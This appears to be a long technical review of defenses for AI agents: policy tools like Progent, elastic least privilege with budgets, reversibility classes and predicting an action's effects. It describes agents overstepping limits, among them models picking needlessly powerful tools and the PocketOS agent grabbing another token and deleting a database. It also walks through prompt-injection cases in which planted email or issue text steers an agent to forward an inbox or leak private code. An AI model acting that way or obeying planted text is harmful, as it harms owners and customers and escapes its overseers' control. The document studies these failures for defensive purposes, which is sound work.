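For example, suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requests.

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted on Slack. The model proposes three more tools, for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and posting messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
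3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes that the agent may post only to that name, and this narrower rule takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the instruction also tricks the model into proposing such a rule, the solver classes the proposal as an expansion, and someone can refuse it.

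The agent's rights therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the attacker writes. The solver can guarantee this because it compares two sets of permitted calls and doesn't have to predict anything. It can't determine whether the task needs those rights, so the language model or a person still has to judge that.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on simulated tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

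In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about expansions therefore gave no protection, and the improvement came from the language model's choice of rules. The first policy, without any updates, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have fairly little to do.

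Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the rights a task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

### How often people achieve least privilege

A common objection is that least privilege sounds good but hardly anyone achieves it. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose a more flexible version of the rule, cite three striking figures:

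- 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed.
- Users of a coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts.
- Six of 11 AI models chose needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of 544 test scenarios.

The original sources support somewhat narrower claims.

A GitHub workflow is an automatic job, such as running tests whenever someone submits code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) studied 447,238 workflows, using data up to July 2021. GitHub let every workflow change the repository's code unless its author set narrower permissions. Only about 900 workflows set any permissions, and the other 99.8% kept the default. Koishybayev and colleagues did not test what each workflow needed, though they argue that most workflow tasks don't require changing the code. The 99.8% figure mainly shows that people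 rarely change a default, which is a good reason to make the default narrow.

The 93% approval rate for permission prompts comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't explain how the company measured it. Most of the commands may have been safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. It puts the approval rate at 97% and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the organisers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers may have been less careful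 because they weren't working on their own code. Still, the result weakens the case for any system that relies on people to approve extra rights, including Progent.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, though plans may also need correcting more often.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave each model six simulated tools for each task. Any of the six could complete the task, but three were more powerful than it required. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. The three ordinary tools each returned a temporary error at first. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying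 all the ordinary ones.

Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. Errors caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 made 53 over-privileged choices, and in only five of them did it pick a powerful tool before trying an ordinary one. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for another token after it ran into a credential problem.

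Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from choosing more privileges than they need. After one model learned to refuse harmful requests, its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at these choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, which is still too high to rely on. Software outside the model therefore needs to keep the agent's rights narrow, without depending on the agent's restraint or on a tired user.

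### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues want narrow rights to be the default and broad rights to be hard to obtain. In their design, elastic least privilege, software outside the model issues and revokes the agent's credentials. This software applies four limits.

- The baseline is the set of rights the agent always has, at no charge.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
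- The ceiling is a list of actions and combinations that the issuer refuses however much budget the agent has left.
- Each extra right comes with a lease, which is a time limit. The issuer withdraws the right when the lease ends, and the agent can give it back sooner.

The most important ceiling comes from Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which concerns three properties of an agent's session:

1. The agent reads text that outsiders may have written.
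2. It can see sensitive data.
3. It can send information out or change something.

An agent may combine any two of these properties, but all three together would let a planted instruction steal data. A session keeps a property after the right that brought it expires, because what the agent read is still in its context. Sub-agents inherit the properties and share the budget, so an agent can't escape either limit by starting copies of itself.

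The issuer charges for every minute that the agent holds an extra right. Each right has a power, w. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, such as changing who has access. More powerful rights also have shorter leases, of up to 60/w minutes, or 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The total charge is

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where the sum covers all the extra rights the agent holds.

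The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − proximity)

Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination's properties that the session already has. If there are several forbidden combinations, the issuer uses the closest. With one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, s = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and with two, s = 3. A third would make s infinite, but the issuer checks the ceiling first and refuses the request. Because s multiplies the whole sum, a right that adds a second property also doubles the contribution of every right the agent already holds.

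The factor h penalises repeated requests. It starts at 1 and rises with each earlier request, even if that request was refused. In the paper's example, each earlier request adds at most 0.25, and this amount halves every 30 minutes.

Holding rights draws on the agent's budget, which refills at a steady rate, r, up to a maximum. In the example, the issuer grants a new right only if the budget could cover ten minutes of holding all the rights the agent would then have. Otherwise it asks the owner, who can approve a top-up for those rights alone. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra rights.

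These rules cap the agent's exposure, meaning the power it holds multiplied by the time it holds it. Since s and h are never below 1, each unit of power costs at least one unit of budget per minute. Over t minutes, therefore,

exposure ≤ starting budget + r × t + top-ups.

With a starting budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour. That would cover a full hour of read access to 15 repositories, or of write access to five through consecutive 20-minute leases. The agent can hold less access when s or h is above 1.

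The cap holds whatever the model does, apart from a short delay while the issuer withdraws a right. But the cap works only if the agent can't act without credentials from the issuer. A stray token like the one at PocketOS would let the agent bypass the system.

The baseline can also change over time. An audit suggests that the owner make an extra right permanent if the agent needed it in most of its recent tasks, and remove permanent rights that the agent doesn't use.

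### A build fix and a prompt injection

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding assistant whose user has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. The budget starts at 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The agent can always read issues in the public repositories. Because outsiders can write those issues, every session starts with one of the three Rule of Two properties, and s starts at 1.5.

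The user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. For six minutes, the agent only reads the code, which costs 1.5 units a minute. It then asks for write access, which adds a second property and raises s to 3. Reading and writing have a combined power of 4, so they would cost 12 units a minute, but the charge for a repeated request raises this to about 14. The agent finishes after another six minutes and gives both rights back. The total cost is

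6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent had asked for both rights at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, its total would have been 20 × 12 = 240 units. Most of the saving comes from giving the rights back promptly. Returning both after 12 minutes would have cut the total to 144, so reading first accounts for only the remaining 51 units saved.

In the next task, the agent summarises public issues, and one of them contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. By the eighth, its budget use has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer combines the request for the ninth with the next 21 and asks the owner about all 22 repositories at once, which should look odd for a task that only involves summarising public issues. About ten minutes later, the budget runs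 out and the agent loses access to the eight repositories it had.

The agent also tries to publish the code by proposing a change to a public repository. The issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. It refuses again 15 minutes after the agent loses access to the private code, because the session still counts as having seen sensitive data.

So the ceiling stopped the leak. The budget only limited how much private code the agent held, to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings of this illustrative simulation to make the design's behaviour visible. It shows how the rules work but not how well they would protect a real company.

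The ceiling would also block some legitimate work. If the user wanted to move private code into a public repository, the owner would have to approve an exception or arrange for a trusted process to pass cleaned-up code to a separate session. The ceiling depends on correct labels. If someone mislabelled a data-publishing tool as having no outside connection, the issuer would allow the leak. An attacker could use up the budget to stop the agent from doing its work.

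### Whether agents respond to prices

Elastic least privilege shows its prices to the agent in the hope that the agent will choose less powerful tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running eight models on the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues. They labelled each tool's description with the tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The models were not charged these costs and could ignore the labels.

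The labels helped most with Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate of over-privileged choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Irrelevant labels in the same format, showing response times, did not lower the rate for any model.

But the labels had more effect on when the models used powerful tools than on whether they used them. In one scenario, Qwen3.5 had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used the same powerful tool. It tried the first tool again, which worked, only when it was also instructed to follow least privilege. With both the labels and the instruction, it completed 51.1% of all scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither.

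Adding labels is easy and worthwhile, but an owner can't rely on them to keep an agent within narrow rights. The experiment also had no budget that could run out, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would be more careful if overspending could stop its task.

### Least privilege with a budget attached

Elastic least privilege combines least privilege with a consequence budget, but I think least privilege provides most of the protection. The baseline, envelope, ceiling and leases all determine which rights the agent has and for how long. In the injection example, the private code would have stayed private even with no budget, but without the ceiling the agent could have published whatever it had collected before the budget ran out.

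The budget is only loosely a consequence budget, because it measures exposure and does not estimate harm. Write access to a repository uses the same amount of the budget whether the repository contains a hobby project or a bank's payment software, as long as the session has the same properties. Fuzzy MLS, the earlier scheme for pricing staff access, at least tried to estimate the expected loss. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their cost measure does not estimate the loss from an attack or the chance of one.

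Exposure can be a poor guide to harm because an agent can do a lot of damage in seconds. The agent in the simulation kept every private repository it opened. Suppose it had instead copied each one in five seconds and given the access back. Copying all 48 would take four minutes. With s = 3 and an average h of about 7, the cost would be roughly

4 × 3 × 7 = 84 units.

That is less than the build fix, and well within the budget of 600. The ceiling would still stop the agent from publishing the code, but the budget would hardly limit what it could read.

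Short leases have the same weakness. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a 20-minute lease on the right to delete would have left plenty of time for it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the owner either forbid a right under the ceiling or require approval for each use if its misuse can't be undone. To follow this advice, the owner has to know which kinds of misuse can be undone.

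## Whether "reversible" has a definite meaning

An owner who wants to forbid actions that can't be undone needs a test for whether an action can be undone. Researchers have proposed several tests, but they give different results even for sending an email, because they differ on what an undo has to restore. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. The *Task-State Governance* tool by Yang and colleagues treats a mistaken notification the same way. But *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes a message to an outsider as irreversible, and POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, scores a tool at zero if an expert has marked it as having an external side effect.

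### Three definitions

**An exact inverse.** Zhai and colleagues wanted agents to cope with users who change their minds halfway through a task. They class an action, a, as reversible if some other action, a⁻¹, cancels it exactly:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec(a) is the effect of the action on the world outside the agent, and id is an operation that changes nothing. For example, an agent can reverse the creation of a file by deleting it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action leaves the world in a state that the user's new instructions allow. For example, an agent that has bought a ticket can cancel it for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive.

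Their last class, idempotent, is for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Their formula for it, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), only means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also satisfies this, since a second deletion has nothing left to delete. Software that relied on the formula would treat deletions as harmless.

A deeper problem is that the definition of "compensable" refers to instructions the user has not yet given. Suppose an agent emails guests about an indoor dinner. A correction is enough if the user later decides on an outdoor barbecue, but not if the user decides that the guests should never have heard about the party. So nobody can be sure whether the email is compensable when the agent sends it.

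Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If an irreversible action conflicts with the new instructions, even a perfect planner can't satisfy them fully. This follows from the definitions, but it also matters in practice. In 1,008 simulated runs, a method that undid work only back to the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 steps per run, while starting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. The first method's quality fell from 3.70 when every tool was harmless or reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. The researchers labelled all the tools in advance, so the experiment measured the benefit of correct labels without testing how to obtain them.

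**A sequence that leads back.** In automated planning, a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, describe the state, s, as a list of variables and their values. An action is reversible in s if some sequence of actions, π, leads back to s:

γ(γ(s, a), π) = s

where γ(s, a) is the state after action a. The sequence can have any number of steps. For example, suppose one-way roads run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. A truck that has driven from A to B can return through C, so the drive is reversible.

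Now suppose a truck can enter a location only if the parking place there is free. The truck can't return to C while another vehicle is parked there, so the same drive is reversible in some states and not in others. Adding parking to the description has changed when the drive counts as reversible, even though the roads are the same.

Med, Chrpa and colleagues extend the definition to actions with more than one possible outcome in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. In their example, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window, and a draught may break the window as it closes. Airing the room is weakly reversible, because undoing it might work but isn't certain to. If closing the door first removes the danger, airing the room is strongly reversible, because undoing it is certain to work eventually. An owner would normally want strong reversibility, though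 even that allows repeated attempts and sets no deadline.

These definitions are precise, but deciding whether an action is reversible is in general as hard as planning itself. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues study types of action, such as loading any package onto any truck, which are more like an agent's tool than a single call to it. They prove that no program can decide in every case whether a type of action is reversible, though one can if the set of objects is fixed. The problem is much easier when the same steps always undo the action, as unloading undoes loading. In that case, checking one example is enough for all packages and trucks.

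**A declared recovery contract.** In Waghmare and Sufi's approach, someone declares in advance, for each tool, what a successful call affects and how recovery would work. Software then applies the declaration to each call instead of searching for a way to undo it.

### Five choices behind every answer

To apply any of the three definitions, someone must first decide which parts of the world count as the state, who must be able to restore it, by when, with how much money and effort, and how to treat what other people did in the meantime.

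Whether an action is reversible depends on what counts as part of the state. A file restored from the recycle bin has the same text as before, so the deletion is reversible if only the text counts. If the system's log also counts, the deletion isn't reversible, because the log now records a deletion and a restoration. The same is true of any action if the state includes a counter that rises by at least one with every action. If the counter starts at n, then after the action and k steps of undoing it, the counter is at least n + 1 + k and can never return to n. So if everything counts as state, nothing is reversible. Zhai and colleagues leave time and computing costs out of the state, since nobody can recover those. But if an owner leaves out too much, such as the file's text, every deletion counts as reversible.

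Whether an action is reversible can depend on who is trying to reverse it. Suppose an agent deletes a database table. The company's database administrator might be able to restore it from a backup in ten minutes, but the agent couldn't, because it has no access to the backup.

Whether a deletion counts as reversible depends on the deadline for undoing it. A recycle bin may empty itself after 30 days, and a shop that has lost its table of orders may need it back within minutes.

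In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues studied administrators of cloud systems, who could accidentally delete a virtual disk and lose all its data. The paper describes undo as a return to an earlier "acceptable" state, so somebody has to decide which states are acceptable.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on what other people do after it. If an administrator restores the orders table from last night's backup, today's orders disappear. Brown and Patterson built an email system that avoids this kind of loss (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). It rewinds everything to a time before the mistake, lets an operator repair the fault, and then replays what users did afterwards. The result is better than the earlier state but different from it, so it would fail a rule requiring exact restoration. Other people can also act on a mistake before anyone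 corrects it. If an agent cuts the price of a $500 product to $5, it can change the price back, but customers may already have bought some.

The three definitions settle these choices differently, and some they leave open.

| Choice | Exact inverse | Sequence that leads back | Recovery contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The world outside the agent, except time and computing costs | Whatever variables the model includes | The effects that someone declares |
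| Who restores it | The agent, with its tools | Anyone who can take the actions in the model | The agent or its user, with rights they already have |
| Deadline | None | None | An optional time limit for undo |
| Cost | Must not be prohibitive | No limit | A known limit, for compensation |
| What others did | Not considered | Nobody else acts | No outsider may have seen or used the change |

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

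Deleting a sent email from the sender's account doesn't delete the recipient's copy, and the recipient may have forwarded it and can't choose to forget what it said. Restoring a backup recovers data the owner has lost but doesn't remove information that someone else has obtained.

An action can be undone cleanly until someone sees its result. In Brown and Patterson's system, an operator might fix a spam filter and replay a day's mail through it. No user notices if the replay removes a message nobody has read. But if a user has read the message, the mailbox no longer matches what they remember, and the system has to explain the difference or compensate for it.

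Some leaks do less harm if the owner acts quickly. If an agent reveals a password, for example, the owner can change it. Changing it compensates for the leak but doesn't undo it, since somebody may already have used the password. Waghmare and Sufi put all intended disclosures to outsiders in their most severe class, and an owner can't move a disclosure to a lower one. This rule is sensible for customer records but excessive for an email that says "See you on Tuesday". Waghmare and Sufi accept that reversibility is a separate question from severity, so an owner needs to judge both.

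They are less clear about unintended disclosure. If editing a calendar entry automatically notifies the guests, they judge the edit only by whether the agent can change the entry back. They acknowledge the need for better guidance on how to distinguish such a notification from an intended message.

### The classes R0 to R4

For Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
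2. The agent or its user can already write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion fails the second requirement. Railway was able to restore the data, but Crane could not do so alone.

They sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each. They also used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

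| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Not needed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact, under the three requirements | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
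| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval | 115 |

A call takes the class of its most serious effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognise is R4. An owner can lower a call to R1 by saving a copy of the state before the call. If the software receives no confirmation that the copy exists, the call goes back to its original class.

Of the 203 tools that change something, only 31 (15%) are in R1. Those 31 matter most for a rule that lets agents act freely whenever they can undo the result, because they are the only tools the rule allows beyond those a read-only agent already has.

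### How stable the labels are

MCP tools often carry annotations from their developers, such as that a tool only reads or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations for 481 tools into their classes and compared the results with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the annotations giving a higher class for 85 and a lower class for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because MCP has no annotation for compensation, so no annotation corresponds to R2. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the agent would have to ask for approval. The comparison doesn't establish which label was right, since both might be wrong.

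They also had a person review 150 of the labels. This person, Sufi, rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft label for 75, or 50.7%. The ratings were higher for 67 tools and lower for six. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale:

- Sufi kept 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels.
- Sufi kept only 17 of the 80 rated labels in R1, R2 and R3.
- Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 stayed there. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

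Waghmare and Sufi warn that this was one co-author's review and not an independent test. For 139 of the tools, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, and some of the proposals contained errors. The 50.7% is therefore not an estimate of accuracy. The disagreements still show that people and software filled gaps in a written specification differently. They made different assumptions, for example, about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery, which are two of the five choices.

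### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi then tested their classes as a rule for when to ask for approval. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and worked out where their software would have stopped the agent. Of these, 1,209 were ordinary tasks and 949 contained planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

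The software also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats every call that could send information out as R4, unless the owner has approved all the destinations.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approvals in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
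| Reversibility classes, with tracking | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but web visits count as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The classes caught all 29 attack actions. Ordinary runs needed nine more approvals, although Waghmare and Sufi had expected fewer. The classes caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule of asking before every write. All 11 involved visits to web pages, which can leak data because an agent can put a secret into the address it requests. When web visits counted as ordinary reading, the new rule did about as well as the simple one. So almost all the improvement came from tracking where information could go rather than from sorting actions by reversibility.

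This fits with the review. If hardly any actions that change something can actually be restored, a rule that exempts only restorable actions from approval will require approval almost as often as one that treats all changes alike. Saving copies beforehand could in principle make more actions restorable, but in the replay it removed only 15 approvals. Fourteen of those were in runs with planted instructions, so it spared users one approval in ordinary work.

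Waghmare and Sufi don't claim their rule would stop every attack. They chose the 29 actions because they could trace them, and they classified the benchmark's tools themselves. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a tired user would have approved the attack anyway.

### Undo in files, Git, databases and browsers

The most useful part of the paper tests whether particular undo methods do what their labels promise.

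The researchers tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file: restoring the saved copy, restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the edit, and merging the versions. All three worked when nobody had changed the file since. When a colleague had changed another paragraph, the first method erased the colleague's work every time, the second left the file for a person to sort out, and merging removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line, merging also left the decision to a person.

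A Git commit, which saves a new version of the code, has the label R1 because Git has a standard command to reverse it. The command worked in ordinary cases. When Git was partway through merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's.

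In SQLite, a small database program, an agent that has created a table can undo this by dropping it. For one type of table, this left behind an empty internal table. In another case, someone had added a row to the agent's new table, so dropping the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the row. The labels could also be too pessimistic. Changing existing data is labelled R4, but the researchers reversed such a change using a saved copy of the old value, without losing a colleague's later edits to other rows.

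Closing a browser tab can lose whatever the user was typing. In the versions tested, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in an unsaved plain text box when the user reopened the tab, while Safari restored an empty box. All three lost text in an unsaved rich-text editor, and all three recovered the draft if the page had been saving it on the computer. The label for closing a tab is R3, though whether the text can be recovered depends on the browser, the page and how the user tries to recover it.

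The researchers ran small tests on artificial data and chose the cases to probe specific claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. The colleague's changes always came before the undo began, so the tests didn't cover two people acting at the same moment. The browser tests used different versions and methods of control, and left out drafts stored on a website's server. The test setup supplied the recovery methods, because the classification software doesn't make backups or restore anything.

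But a single counterexample disproves a promise that an action is always reversible, and the tests produced several. The database passed a test of returning to its earlier state but lost someone's data, so restoring that state and protecting later work are separate goals.

### Who should make the choices

A rule can work with a relative definition of "reversible" if it states the choices the definition depends on. An example is "The agent may delete a file in the project folder if its owner can restore the contents and permissions within 24 hours, for less than $10, without losing anyone else's later changes." This rule specifies who must be able to restore the file, what they must be able to restore, how quickly, at what cost, and with what effect on other people's work, so two people who apply it to the same file should reach the same answer. Least privilege is relative too, because the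 smallest set of rights depends on what the task includes.

Exact reversibility also has an advantage over compensation across many actions, because no cancellation fees accumulate. This holds only while nobody else changes the same things, so an owner with many agents working on shared files can't rely on it.

The rule must apply to a specific call in its circumstances, not to a tool's name. A Git commit is usually restorable, but not during a merge. Whether an action is reversible can also change after the agent takes it. A deletion that the agent could reverse at 9:00 may be harmful to reverse at 9:05 if a colleague has since created a file with the same name. Software should therefore check again before undoing an action, as the cautious methods did in the file and database tests.

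The agent shouldn't decide what counts as reversible, just as it shouldn't be able to edit Atomix's labels. The tool's provider knows what the tool changes, what it saves and for how long, and who can restore what was saved. But a provider may prefer labels that make its product easy to use, and MCP's specification warns clients not to trust annotations unless they trust the source. The owner is in the best position to decide what matters, how soon it must be restored and what cost is acceptable.

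However, owners may define the state to suit their own interests. If PocketOS had counted only its database as the state, the deletion would have counted as reversed once Railway restored the data, despite the rental firms' lost weekend. People outside the company therefore need some protection that the owner can't remove. Waghmare and Sufi's ban on lowering the class of a disclosure is one example, and a customer's contract could add others, such as a maximum time without service.

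Keeping these declarations accurate takes a lot of work, because each tool needs its own conditions and any update can change them. An owner could start with the few tools an agent uses most.

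## Whether an action's consequences can be predicted before it is allowed

A label describes what a tool can do, but the harm depends on what one particular call will do. Suppose a car rental firm asks an agent to clear test bookings out of its live database, and the agent proposes this command:

`DELETE FROM bookings WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

The command deletes every booking whose email address contains "test". The table holds 40 test bookings, but the command would also delete the bookings of 12 real customers, including one whose address begins with "greatest". The firm's software emails a cancellation notice whenever a booking is deleted, so those customers would also be told that their car bookings were cancelled.

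To check an agent's rights, a server only has to look up whether the agent may delete rows from this table, and the answer is the same for one row or all of them. Impact-based authorization, which allows or refuses an action by its expected effects, has to predict before the deletion that the 12 customers would lose their bookings. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm much as Fuzzy MLS does for leaks, as p × c, where p is the probability that an action is wrong and c is the severity of the consequences if it is.

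The tool's maker or owner can declare an action's effects in advance, a dry run in a copy of the system can reveal them, or a model can predict them when the agent proposes the action.

### Effects declared in advance

MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers attach four hints to a tool. These cover whether the tool only reads data, whether it does anything irreversible, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and whether it reaches outside services (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

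A general tool for running database commands should carry the destructive hint, because it can delete anything. But the hint is the same whether a command deletes one row or empties the table. The rental firm can learn from the hint that the tool needs care, but not that this call will affect 12 customers.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Developers mostly annotated either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). In a larger census of 98,291 tools, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found that hints were widely used but gave only coarse information about each call.

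Declarations can also be false. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. It flagged mismatches in 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%), and about a quarter of those had side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as a way to "execute SQL queries safely" on a database of salaries, but its code ran any command it received and saved the changes. A tool like that would have carried out the rental firm's deletion without any check.

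When the researchers checked 400 of the comparison's results by hand, eight of the 200 flagged tools had accurate descriptions and five of the 200 cleared tools had false ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, the model wrongly flagged about 76 tools and missed about 380, so the true share of tools with false descriptions is nearer 13%.

A more detailed declaration can specify which resources a call will read or change. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and online shop in which every tool declares whether it computes, reads, writes or destroys, and which resources it reads and writes. A tool that moves a calendar event, for example, declares that it changes that event. If the software doesn't yet know which event the agent means, it assumes that the call could affect any event. Nobody can tell which addresses contain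 "test" without looking at the data, so for the rental firm's command this method would forecast that any booking could be affected, which is correct but too broad to be much help.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether small language models can learn to ask for confirmation before making destructive tool calls. An untrained model made 94 such calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and training eliminated them. But in 547 tasks with shop tools that none of the models had trained on, the untrained model made seven unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. Another version, trained with tool descriptions that declared the tools' effects, made 19, which was not significantly fewer than 24. The models had apparently learned to be careful with particular tools rather than with destructive effects in general. An open-ended agent will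 keep encountering new tools, so software outside the model should enforce the declarations.

### A dry run in a copy

A dry run on a copy of the database would delete 52 rows from the bookings table, and an owner who expected 40 would stop the command before it ran on the real data. A dry run can also reveal effects that nobody declared. If the database automatically deletes the payment records attached to each booking, those disappear from the copy too.

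A dry run on a copy is reliable only if the copy matches the real system. Another customer might book a car between the dry run and the real deletion. A database can avoid this problem by running the command on the live table inside a transaction, counting the affected rows, and making the deletion permanent only if the count is acceptable. The check and the change then use the same data, though other users may have to wait.

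Differences in settings are harder to spot. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up script that empties a folder named in a setting. On GitHub's build machines, the setting usually points to the project's folder. On the real machine in the example, the setting is missing, so the script deletes system programs instead. The paper uses this example to illustrate a model's wrong prediction, but a dry run on a build machine would be just as misleading.

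A copy also can't show effects outside the system. If the rental firm disconnects the copy from its email service, the dry run sends no cancellation notices, but if it doesn't, customers receive real ones. People's reactions are even harder to reproduce, because a copy of the company's software doesn't include the people it deals with. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws.

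Dry runs of single actions can also miss problems that arise when the actions are combined. For example, a flight and a hotel may each fit the travel budget but together exceed it, so the two bookings would need a joint dry run.

Many tools offer no dry run. Trofimov and Novikov list dry runs among the features tools need for safe multi-step work, and find that MCP's standard hints can't fully express any of those features. Zhang and colleagues allow a sandboxed trial only when the action is reversible or the tool provides a way to rehearse it. Dry runs are therefore least available for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, where the owner most needs a forecast. Published measurements of how often a dry run matches the real result are hard to find, so the case for dry runs is based on how they work.

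### Models that predict the outcome

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained software to estimate reversibility from the order of events in recordings. If the recordings often show an intact vase before a broken one and never the reverse, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. The method needs no labels, but it depends on what the recordings include. An action that people could undo but never did would look irreversible.

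Language models made it possible to predict an action's results in words. In ToolEmu (2024), Ruan and colleagues used a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so testers could see risky behaviour without real damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks. The remaining 31.2% is an acceptable error rate for finding weaknesses before release, but a high one for deciding whether to allow an action.

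Newer models learn to predict results directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one that predicts exactly what a terminal will show after a command. Imgrund and colleagues tested it and Meta's Code World Model on 700 short scripts they designed to be hard to predict. The models had to predict the text each script would print and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the script succeeded or failed.

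| | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text exactly right | 48% | 23% |
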